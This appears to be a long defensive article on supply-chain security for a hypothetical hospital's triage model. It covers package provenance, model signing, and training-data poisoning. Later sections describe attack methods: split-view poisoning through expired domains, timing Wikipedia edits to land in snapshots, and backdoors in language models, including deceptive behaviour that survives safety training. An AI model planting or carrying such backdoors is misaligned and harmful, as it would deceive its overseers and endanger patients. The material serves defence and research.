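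OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and copied some credentials from the repositories those employees could use. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's applications, so the company had to replace its certificates again, days after retiring the one exposed in the axios attack. After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun to roll out a waiting period for new packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the attack there affected only the company's GitHub environment, not its customers' systems.

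An outside researcher published a full description of the malware about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases. Removal took longer, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. For nearly all the affected packages, TanStack could only mark the versions as bad and wait for npm's staff to remove them. Until then, people could still install them. When TanStack wrote its postmortem, it did not yet know how many people had done so.

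### How the attestations could be genuine

Suppose the hospital had installed one of the malicious TanStack packages and checked its provenance with care. The check would have passed at every step:

- The certificate led back to Sigstore's authority and was valid when the log recorded the signature. Fulcio had issued it in exchange for a real GitHub token.
- The certificate named the expected identity, the release workflow on the main branch of TanStack's repository. The malicious code was running inside that workflow.
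- The hash in the statement matched the downloaded file, because the attackers had signed the malicious file itself.

The attackers forged nothing, and every field in the provenance statement was accurate. The package came from a run of TanStack's release workflow on GitHub's machines. However, the file contained more than TanStack's source code produces, contrary to what a user would naturally assume. The provenance identifies the run and its starting commit, but it doesn't list everything that influenced the run, such as the contents of a cache.

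The first two malicious versions of Ultralytics had valid attestations 17 months before the TanStack compromise, as Nesbitt also notes, although some reports called TanStack the first case of malware with them. TanStack may have been the first case with SLSA build provenance, since the Ultralytics versions had only PyPI's publish attestations. In both cases, the attestations correctly recorded a hijacked workflow, but to users they looked the same as attestations from a normal one.

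### Did SLSA level 3 fail?

Several reports said that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid SLSA level 3 attestations. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* repeats the claim that the malware could create them. If that were right, SLSA's highest build level would have failed to stop an attack that used a cache and a stolen token, both of which it is supposed to guard against.

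SLSA's maintainers reply that the signatures were valid but the SLSA level was too low. npm provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. The maintainers say the TanStack attack broke all three of level 3's isolation rules, so a platform that enforced them would have blocked this route.

The maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but they are right that a platform that allows the attack doesn't meet the level 3 rules, even if a news report says it does. The mistake is easy to make because provenance identifies the build platform but doesn't certify its level, so users have to check the level themselves. Anyone who assumed that valid provenance meant an isolated build would have trusted these packages.

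Level 3 would also have left part of the problem unsolved. SLSA doesn't cover whether a workflow's trigger is safe, so it doesn't address the first weakness, which the maintainers note attackers have also used to steal publishing credentials. An attacker with such a credential could publish a package without provenance. npm accepts such packages, so the hospital would be protected only if its own tools rejected them.

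The maintainers concede a more basic limit: "A signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." If malicious code runs inside a trusted build, the platform can accurately record what happened but not whether the developers intended it, and no SLSA level guarantees that they did.

Stricter provenance rules would not have closed this gap either. A rule requiring the expected repository and workflow would have accepted the TanStack packages. SLSA's source track would probably have passed them too, since the commits that started the two runs were ordinary fixes. The maintainers suggest an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package. Both TanStack runs failed, so the alert could have come within minutes, but malware that didn't break the tests would not have triggered it.

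TanStack criticizes trusted publishing for having no review of individual releases. As a partial remedy, PyPI recommends configuring GitHub to require a person's approval before the publishing job starts. This would make tokens harder to steal, but the approver would still have to notice that something was wrong with the release.

### Which controls would have worked

The table shows how six controls would have performed against the four attacks. It assumes the hospital's tools enforce each control and its lockfile and mirror snapshot predate the attack. "Stopped" means the malicious version would not have been installed, "revealed" means the control would have exposed a problem to anyone who looked, and "missed" means the package would have passed.

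Hash pinning and a static mirror work well under these assumptions because they keep the hospital on old versions. Pinning would not have protected an engineer who upgraded LiteLLM during the attack. Staff who added a TanStack package to the mirror that evening could have checked its provenance and found nothing wrong.

A cooldown would have protected engineers who were upgrading, though the attackers' mistakes sped up the discovery of the LiteLLM and TanStack compromises. The LiteLLM malware crashed machines, and the TanStack malware broke tests. TanStack says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. A one-day wait would probably still have been enough, but a less noticeable attack could go undetected for more than a day.

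An independent rebuild is the only one of the six that examines a new version's contents. It would have caught the code added through the Ultralytics and TanStack caches, because a rebuilder works from the source on separate machines, without the project's cache. Many legitimate packages also fail to match their rebuilds, so a mismatch would have justified a closer look more than an automatic alarm.

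| Control | Ultralytics | LiteLLM | axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry signature | Missed. PyPI doesn't sign packages. | Missed. npm signs whatever it accepts, including uploads with a stolen token. | Missed. npm signed the malicious versions like any others. |
| Provenance from the expected workflow | Missed the first two versions, which had valid attestations. Revealed the last two, which had none. | Missed. Normal releases had no attestations, so a missing one meant nothing. | Stopped 1.14.1, because earlier 1.x releases came through trusted publishing and this one didn't. | Missed. The provenance was genuine and named the right workflow. |
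| Hash pinning | Stopped. The lockfile would have kept an older version. | Stopped. LiteLLM's own container image escaped this way. | Stopped, if the lockfile also covered indirect dependencies. | Stopped. Most of the packages had a clean version from March 15. |
| One-day cooldown | Stopped. The first version was gone after about 12 hours. | Stopped. PyPI quarantined it after 2 hours and 32 minutes. | Stopped. npm removed both versions within three hours. | Probably stopped. A public warning came after half an hour, but npm took hours to remove the files. |
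| Static mirror | Stopped, unless staff copied a new version while it was on PyPI. | Stopped, and the short exposure made an accidental copy unlikely. | Stopped. The snapshot would have held neither the new axios nor plain-crypto-js. | Stopped, unless staff added a new version that evening. |
| Independent rebuild | Revealed. The cache had added code that was not in the source. | Revealed. The main branch contained no malicious code. | Revealed. The repository had no commit for 1.14.1 to rebuild. | Revealed. A clean build would have lacked the malware. |

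## Signing and verifying model weights

The hospital's largest download is its language model, which usually comes from a hub account the hospital has never dealt with. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) has provided a common way to sign models since 2025. It reuses much of the machinery for signing packages, but it must also handle files of many gigabytes and models that consist of a whole folder.

### What a published model contains

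For a language model with 70 billion parameters, the folder might look like this:

| File | What it holds | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weight files of about 20 GB each | The learned numbers | Insert a backdoor |
| config.json | The model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers | Alter the structure, or direct the loading software to other code |
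| tokenizer.json | The table that splits text into pieces (tokens) and numbers them | Make the model read one word as another |
| tokenizer_config.json | Settings, often with a template that arranges a conversation for the model | Add hidden instructions to every conversation |
| Python files, in some models | Code for designs that the standard libraries don't support | Run any program on the hospital's machine |

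If the developer signed only the weights, an attacker could swap the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to "chest" and "parking". The model would then receive "parking pain" whenever a patient wrote "chest pain", and the signature would still be valid because the weights had not changed.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if every file is signed separately, anyone could mix files from different releases, such as this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and each would still carry a valid signature. If the developer signs the folder as one block instead, they have to process the whole 140 GB folder again after correcting one line of config.json. Hubs also often offer the same weights in several formats, and a user who needs only one would have to download the rest to check the signature.

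### How OMS works

OMS signs a list of hashes instead. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and the usual tool for it is a Python package called model-signing. Signing and checking go as follows:

1. The developer's tool hashes every file in the folder, skipping Git's own files.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a standard form.
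3. It signs the manifest, which is an in-toto statement like the ones that package attestations use.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking it (a certificate, for example) in one small file, often called model.sig. This file sits beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. After downloading the model, the hospital's tool checks the signature on the manifest and whether the signer is the expected one. It then hashes the hospital's copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest.
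6. The hospital repeats step 5 just before it loads the model into memory.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends verifying a model's signature when it is downloaded and again before it is loaded. The first check catches a file altered on the hub or in transit. The second catches changes made on the hospital's own storage, where the model may sit for months within reach of many staff accounts.

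People forget manual checks, so the second one needs to be automated. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a Kubernetes add-on that verifies a model before a program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. The add-on was in early alpha at the time. It acts only on programs that carry a certain label, so an engineer who forgets the label gets no check and no warning. Someone could also change the model in the short time between the check and loading. The hospital can remove most of this risk by giving the program read-only access to the model's storage and preventing other accounts from writing there.

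### How long it takes

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Hashing it at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. Downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so checking the hash afterward adds roughly 6% to the download time.

A 70-second delay is more noticeable before loading, especially if the hospital restarts its servers often. OMS can therefore hash large files in pieces. With the tool's default piece size of 1 GB, the manifest holds 140 hashes for the weights, or 4,480 bytes. Eight processor cores could hash different pieces at the same time and finish in about nine seconds, but only if the storage delivered 16 GB per second, which is more than a single drive usually can.

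The choice of hash function also affects how long verification takes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters on an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the function. If each parameter takes four bytes, that is about 0.25 GB per second, and the 140 GB model would need more than nine minutes at that rate. Their system hashes on the GPU and was up to 269 times as fast with SHA-3, but at most 30 times as fast with SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions. Hashing on the GPU also moves the check to the last possible moment, when the weights are already in the memory where the model will run.

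### When one file is swapped

Suppose an intruder on the hub replaces the tokenizer and leaves everything else alone. The hospital's tool would find the following (with invented and shortened hashes):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the hospital's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5e0c17… | 5e0c17… | Same |
| tokenizer.json | 91bd42… | c47a08… | Different |
| First weight file | 30f9e6… | 30f9e6… | Same |
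| Six other weight files | … | … | Same |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed. But under OMS a model passes only if every file matches the manifest, so the whole model fails verification. If the intruder also writes c47a08… into the manifest, the signature no longer matches it, and verification fails one step earlier, at the signature check.

Red Hat engineers signed a small Granite model from IBM, deleted config.json and ran the check again. The tool returned "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch", which doesn't identify the missing file. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the tool added details about the cause.

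The release notes also record a worse problem. Before version 1.0.1, the command-line tool could report that verification had failed, then report that it had passed and return the exit code for success. A script that checked only the exit code would have loaded the altered model. The hospital should test this check as it tests its package settings, by swapping a file on purpose.

It should also avoid the tool's option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. The option is convenient when engineers keep notes in the folder, but with it on, a Python file added by an intruder would go unnoticed.

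### Which key to sign with

The OMS manifest is the same whichever kind of key the publisher uses. The kind of key affects what the hospital has to know beforehand and what happens when something goes wrong.

| Option | What the hospital needs | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The expected identity, such as a company email address or a build workflow, and the service that vouches for it | No long-lived key to steal, and a public log in which the publisher can spot signatures it didn't make | Depends on outside services, and the signing events are public unless the publisher runs a private copy of Sigstore |
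| Company certificate | The company's certificate, from a source the hospital trusts | Fits the certificate systems that large companies already run | A thief who copies the private key can sign until somebody notices and revokes it |
| Plain key | The public key | Simple, and needs no outside service | Nothing ties the key to a name, and the publisher has to reach every user when it changes |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default, partly because a company that monitors the Sigstore log could detect an insider signing a model in the company's name. The recommendation seems right for a large developer with users in many places.

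A plain key is good enough for the hospital's own fine-tuned model, because only a few servers will ever load it and the hospital can put the public key on each of them by hand. The private key is best kept in a hardware device that signs on request and never releases it, which the tool also supports.

NVIDIA uses a company certificate, and its *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download it from the same service that delivers the model and the signature. This has the same weakness as a hash listed beside the file, because an intruder who controlled the service could replace all three. The hospital should keep the certificate from its first download, confirm it by another route if it can, and question any later change.

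### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that this made NGC the first major hub to offer such signatures. Signed models have a badge on their page. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and the catalog includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. For those, the signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they match what the developer released.

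OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes another approach, an experimental prototype that Google tested on Kaggle, its hub for data scientists. Authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one through Sigstore under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes no extra effort from authors, but anyone who broke into an author's account would get valid signatures too.

Hugging Face, the largest hub with more than two million models, did not sign uploads in late 2025. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion on the signing tool's project page, ralphbean noted this and said that talks with Hugging Face were on the OMS roadmap. The company doesn't seem to have announced signing since. Publishers can still put their own signature file in a model's folder. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a company email address, but describes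 the feature as experimental in *Signature verification*.

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on any hub. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but it came out before OMS existed. Its general findings may still apply. Registries that required signatures got more of them, and maintainers who started signing tended to continue, so the hard part was getting them to start. Hubs could remove that obstacle by signing models automatically at upload, so their decisions matter more than those of individual developers. For now, the hospital should expect the model it wants to be unsigned.

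The hospital can still use OMS on an unsigned model. After testing the model, the security team hashes and signs its folder, and the servers refuse any model without that signature. The signature doesn't show who made the model, but it ensures that the servers run the copy the team tested.

### Code inside model files

A signature covers whatever was in the files when the publisher signed them, including any program hidden in a pickle file. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) describes a pickle file as a stream of instructions for a small virtual machine. One instruction can name a Python function, and another can call it with arguments from the file. In a legitimate model file, the function might create an empty array to hold the weights. An attacker can instead name the function that runs system commands and supply a command that downloads malware.

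Such files seem to be rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) ran 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face under observation and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about 1 in 3,400. Some of these may be harmless, but the study left out models that need extra software to run, where an attacker might prefer to hide code. A hospital that picks a well-known model faces a smaller risk than one that tries dozens of obscure ones.

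The remedy is a format that holds only weights, such as safetensors. A safetensors file begins with a plain-text header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has also restricted by default what pickle files may do. In earlier versions, a flaw in the same restricted mode let a specially made file run code anyway, so refusing pickle files is safer than relying on the restriction. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule that organizations can enforce alongside signature checks.

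A safe weight format protects only the weight files. A model's folder may also contain Python code, which the transformers library runs if the engineer sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Engineers often set it because the instructions on the model's page include it. The hospital should prefer models that don't need it, or have somebody read the code first, which is feasible because the files are usually short.

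### Names that change hands

Hubs identify a model by an account name and a model name, such as clinic-ai/triage-70b (an invented example). If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can upload a different model to the old address. Any script that still downloads from that address will fetch the new files without an error.

A stranger can sign model weights too, so a hospital using them is protected only if its software requires the original signer's signature. That is impossible for a model that was never signed. Someone else may also gain control of the signer's identity. If the publisher signed under an email address and later let the domain expire, whoever buys the domain could receive mail at that address and perhaps sign as the publisher.

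Pinning an exact revision protects against substituted files without signatures. Hugging Face stores models in Git, which computes an identifier for each saved version from its contents, including the SHA-256 hashes of large weight files. If the hospital's script requests a specific identifier instead of the latest version, a stranger who takes over the model's name can't supply different files under that identifier, and the download fails instead.

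A failed download can be a problem if a server needs the model that night, so the hospital should also keep its own copy. As with packages, pinning doesn't help if the engineer picked a look-alike model. Some models' configuration files also refer to code in a second repository, which needs its own pin.

### Backdoors from before signing

If someone tampers with a model during training, the developer signs the tampered model. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. A signature made at publication would still have been valid for those models. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that nobody can alter the model unnoticed in between. Neither signature detects tampering with the training data or during training itself.

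The hospital also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Kurita and colleagues in which backdoors planted in a model survived later fine-tuning. In another, by Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive behavior persisted through several kinds of training, including training on adversarial examples. The researchers designed these backdoors to last, so the results show that backdoors can survive training, not that they usually do.

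Finally, the hospital can test the model by comparing its answers with nurses' urgency judgments on a few hundred past messages. This finds a model that is bad in general, but to find a backdoor the hospital also has to guess what triggers an attacker might choose. Guessing is practical if the backdoor makes the model treat every message mentioning a certain drug as routine. A hospital that stocks 2,000 drugs can insert each name into 50 urgent messages and run all 100,000 variants.

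That approach fails for triggers nobody would think of. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible triggers. Trying them all at a thousand tests per second would take about 4,000 years. Passing a behavioral test is therefore good evidence that a model can do its job but weak evidence that it has no backdoor. The hospital can reduce the harm from a backdoor by limiting what the model decides, for example by having a nurse look at every message within a few hours, regardless of the model's output.

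CoSAI would also let publishers sign statements about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. Signing makes later changes to the score detectable, but the score is only as reliable as whoever ran the test.

### Testing where a model came from

Most models have no signed history, and the information on their hub pages can be wrong. For example, a publisher may claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of somebody else's. In 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares two models and estimates whether they have a common origin.

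The tool first compares the models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If these don't settle the matter, it compares the weights in five ways:

- Every language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The tool checks whether the same tokens lie close together in both models, a pattern that fine-tuning largely preserves.
- It compares the sizes of these embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in the training data.
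- It compares the normalization layers, small parts of the model that keep numbers within a workable range and that fine-tuning barely changes.
- It compares how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last.
- It compares a sample of the weights directly. Models trained independently should show almost no correlation.

The tool combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It leaves tokenizers out of the score because many unrelated models use the same one.

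Cisco tested its toolkit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and it classified 107 pairs correctly. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 98.1% of the pairs it called related were related, and it found 94.6% of the related pairs. That works out to three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco says all four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers, which explains the missed relationships better than it explains the false match.

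The tool falsely matched one of 56 unrelated pairs, a rate of about 1.8%. It can also search for a model's relatives in a database of around 150 base models, and at that rate it would return two or three false matches for a model with no relatives there. The true rate may be lower because Cisco filled its test with difficult cases, but one error is not enough to estimate it.

The quick first stage can also mislead. If two models have identical architecture specifications, the tool can label them as related without looking at the weights, so someone could pass off an unrelated model by copying the specifications of a famous one. A hospital that uses the tool to check a publisher's claim should therefore look at the weight comparison too.

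Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the company VAIL, tested the method on real model families. NVIDIA's documentation says that some of its Nemotron models were built on weights from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. For each of 22 such models, the researchers looked at the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184. On average, 20.9% of these neighbors were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalog. For Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama, the share of Qwen neighbors was zero. The fingerprints agree with the documented history but would be a poor substitute for it, because about four in five of the closest neighbors of known Qwen descendants came from other families.

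The study treats a fingerprint as a detection signal, not as proof that one model derives from another. Similar weights can prompt an investigation, but confirming the link requires better evidence, such as official documentation that names the parent model. A signature, by contrast, matches one exact set of files, identifies a signer who can be held to account, and cannot be faked without the signer's key or identity.

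Cisco designed its comparisons so that fine-tuning wouldn't hide a model's origin, and in its test the tool recognized every ordinary fine-tuned copy. If an attacker fine-tuned a backdoor into a copy of Llama, the copy would probably still score close to 1.0 against the original. The result would correctly show the hospital that its model descends from Llama, but not that someone had tampered with it. The tool is more useful when researchers discover a backdoor in a widely used base model, because the hospital can then check whether its own model is likely to be a descendant, even if the publisher never mentioned the connection.

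## Tracing and signing training data

Comparing weights can link the hospital's model to its ancestors, but it can't show which examples any of them learned from. Poisoned examples can give a model a backdoor before anyone signs it, so the data needs its own protection. Hashes, signatures and logs can protect data much as they protect packages, but the job is harder because many dataset publishers, unlike package registries, don't store the files they list.

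### Datasets that are lists of addresses

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption for the image found there. The publisher distributes only the list because the images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules make it risky to share them. Developers have to download the images from the original websites, so two who do this a year apart may get different images if the websites have changed. The list has no hashes of the images, so developers can't use it to detect these changes.

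Engineers can read a package's source code and rebuild the package from it, but a photograph or a patient's question has no source code. A poisoned example may also look like an ordinary mistake. If a message about chest pain is labeled "routine", either a tired nurse or an attacker may have mislabeled it.

### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an attacker could exploit the time between when a dataset lists an image's web address and when someone downloads the image. When the owner of a domain name stops renewing it, anyone can register it and serve new images at the old addresses. The dataset's list stays the same, but everyone who downloads from then on gets the attacker's images. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person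 who trains on it see different content.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain in ten popular datasets. By buying expired domains, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Older lists are easier targets because more of their domains have expired, but COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

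Such small shares can be enough to poison a model. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have useful ones. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. Attempts to make the model give a particular image a false label succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to make it classify a particular image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

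To see whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method, and found none.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

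Many training sets include Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit at a random time would rarely end up in a copy. However, the copying program works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach a given article:

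expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot began at 00:00 and reached the article on chest pain at 09:40, the next one, beginning at 00:10, should reach it at about 09:50. An attacker who edits the article shortly before then may get the change into the snapshot, where it stays even after an editor reverts it on the website. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

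"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles by editing them just before they are copied into the snapshots used for training. The researchers' predictions of when each article would be copied were usually right to within about 30 minutes, and about a third of the reverted edits they studied had stayed up for more than an hour. They made no edits themselves and relied on past edit records. Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%, although the estimate allows only one attempt per article. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and developers of models for those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

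### What publishers have changed

The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets, including LAION's, now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three datasets released after their paper had no hashes. Two older datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already included hashes, but nearly all the download scripts people had written for them didn't check the hashes.

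A strict check also discards a lot of harmless data. Conceptual Captions, one of the ten datasets, listed 3.3 million images in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep many of these. But it would offer little protection, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

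Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies for Wikipedia. The copying program could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors need about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit would have roughly a 10% chance of still being there when the program copied the article. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, much like a cooldown for packages. Editors catch about 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Both remedies depend on editors recognizing the edit as malicious. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but two years later the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) still described the snapshot times as predictable.

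### Protecting the hospital's dataset

Suppose the hospital trains on 60,000 of its own messages and a public list of 40,000 medical questions. It can protect this data in five steps, which the NSA recommends:

1. When the publisher of the public list adds a question, it hashes the question together with its urgency label and puts the hash in the list.
2. The hospital's download program fetches each question, hashes it with its label, and discards it if the result differs from the listed hash.
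3. Staff look through the remaining questions for errors and suspicious patterns, then add the hospital's own messages. The data manager builds a hash tree over all the items and signs the root.
4. From then on, nobody overwrites an item. Anyone who changes one stores the new version beside the old one and signs an entry in a ledger, an append-only record of what changed and why.
5. Before each training run, a program checks the signatures and hashes every item it is about to use. If any check fails, the run stops, and the security team compares the whole dataset with the ledger to look for other changes.

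The hash has to cover everything the model learns from. One released version of LAION-5B hashed only each image's web address and caption, which would not have revealed a replaced image. If the hospital hashed only the text of its messages, an intruder could relabel every chest pain message as routine without changing any hash. For the public questions, hashing the extracted text is better than hashing the whole web page, because a new advertisement on the page would make the whole-page check fail.

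At about a kilobyte per item, the hospital's dataset comes to 100 megabytes, which a server can hash in a fraction of a second. The hashes for LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes, less than a tenth of a percent of the space the images need. Signing only the root will matter more with quantum-resistant signatures because they are larger.

Suppose a triage nurse notices that message 18204, from a patient whose arm had suddenly gone numb, has the label "routine". The nurse changes it to "urgent". A week later, the privacy officer finds a phone number in another message and removes it. The ledger would then contain these entries, among others (the hashes are invented and shortened):

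| Entry | Item | Hash | What happened | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18204 | Message 18204 | d31c… | Added with the label "routine" | Data manager |
| 41077 | Message 41077 | 80be… | Added with the label "routine" | Data manager |
| 96001 | Message 18204 | 6fa9… | Label changed to "urgent", because sudden numbness can be a sign of a stroke | Triage nurse |
| 96002 | Message 41077 | 27d4… | Phone number removed from the text | Privacy officer |

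The program needs the ledger to distinguish the nurse's correction from tampering, because both change the hash. It checks message 18204 against the hash in the message's latest entry, 6fa9…. If an intruder changes the stored label back to "routine", the item hashes to d31c…, which matches only the outdated entry, so training stops.

An employee authorized to sign changes could still enter a false correction, but investigators could see in the ledger who made it and what the old label was. To prevent the most dangerous changes, the hospital could require a second signature to downgrade a message from "urgent" to "routine". An administrator who controlled both the ledger and the keys could rewrite the whole record. Sending the latest root hash to an outside auditor every week can make such changes detectable, as they are in Sigstore's log.

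A patient may also ask the hospital to delete a message. The hospital can then delete the text and keep the ledger entry, which contains only the hash. But somebody could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it. The hospital should therefore mix a random value into each hash and delete this value along with the message.

Publishers of public datasets could keep a similar record for everyone. Carlini and colleagues suggest logging the lists publicly, much as Go's checksum database does for packages, so that a publisher can't secretly give one customer a different list.

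### Content Credentials

The hospital's ledger covers data only from the moment it arrives. Content Credentials can start earlier, when a camera takes a photo or a program creates an image. They come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes the standard. For a photo, they work as follows:

1. The camera writes a manifest, a set of statements about the photo, such as when and with what device somebody took it.
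2. It hashes the image data and adds the hash to the manifest, which ties the statements to this one image.
3. It signs the manifest and stores it inside the image file, with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. An editing program that supports the standard writes a new manifest for the edited photo and names the original as an ingredient.

Anyone who receives the photo can check the signature and compare the hash with the image. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use the same method for training data. Text and binary dataset files have no place for an embedded manifest, so the publisher puts it in a separate file beside them, as OMS does for models. One manifest can list many files with their hashes. It can also record which files belong to the training set and which to the test set, because an attacker could harm a model by moving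 examples between the two sets.

A valid credential proves that the holder of the signing key made the statements in it about this exact file, but not that they are true. If a patient sends the hospital a photo of a rash, the credential may show which phone took it and when, but not whose arm is in it or whether the diagnosis in the caption is right. A camera would also sign a photo of a picture on a screen.

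Credentials are easy to lose. If the hospital's messaging system shrinks a photo to save space, its image data changes and its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. Many programs also drop embedded metadata when they save a new version, which removes the credential. Training pipelines routinely resize and crop images, with the same result. To keep the history, the hospital has to check the credential when the original arrives and record the outcome in its ledger. It can then enter the smaller photo as a new version that refers to the original.

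A missing credential reveals little, because most images on the web have never had one and an attacker can remove one by saving the file again. A developer who accepted only images with valid credentials would exclude most of the images on the web.

### Poison that was there from the start

A question poisoned before the publisher listed it will pass every hash check, as will a model poisoned before it was signed. The damage depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs, which seems to be a small amount.

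For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Because larger models train on more text, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

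At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not. This suggests that the poisoned share of the training data did not matter, since the largest models should otherwise have been the hardest to poison.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is what the hospital does. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This is a problem for the NSA guidance published five months earlier, which suggests, as one remedy, adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them.

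Clean data probably helps more against general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text, without any trigger. The damage grew with the share of poisoned data, so developers can reduce it by adding clean data.

Reading a sample of the data won't reliably find the poison either. If 250 of the hospital's 100,000 items were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would see two or three on average, with an 8% chance of seeing none. The reviewer would also have to recognize them as poisoned. The largest models in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. If 250 of those were poisoned, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing one.

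Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. The study didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

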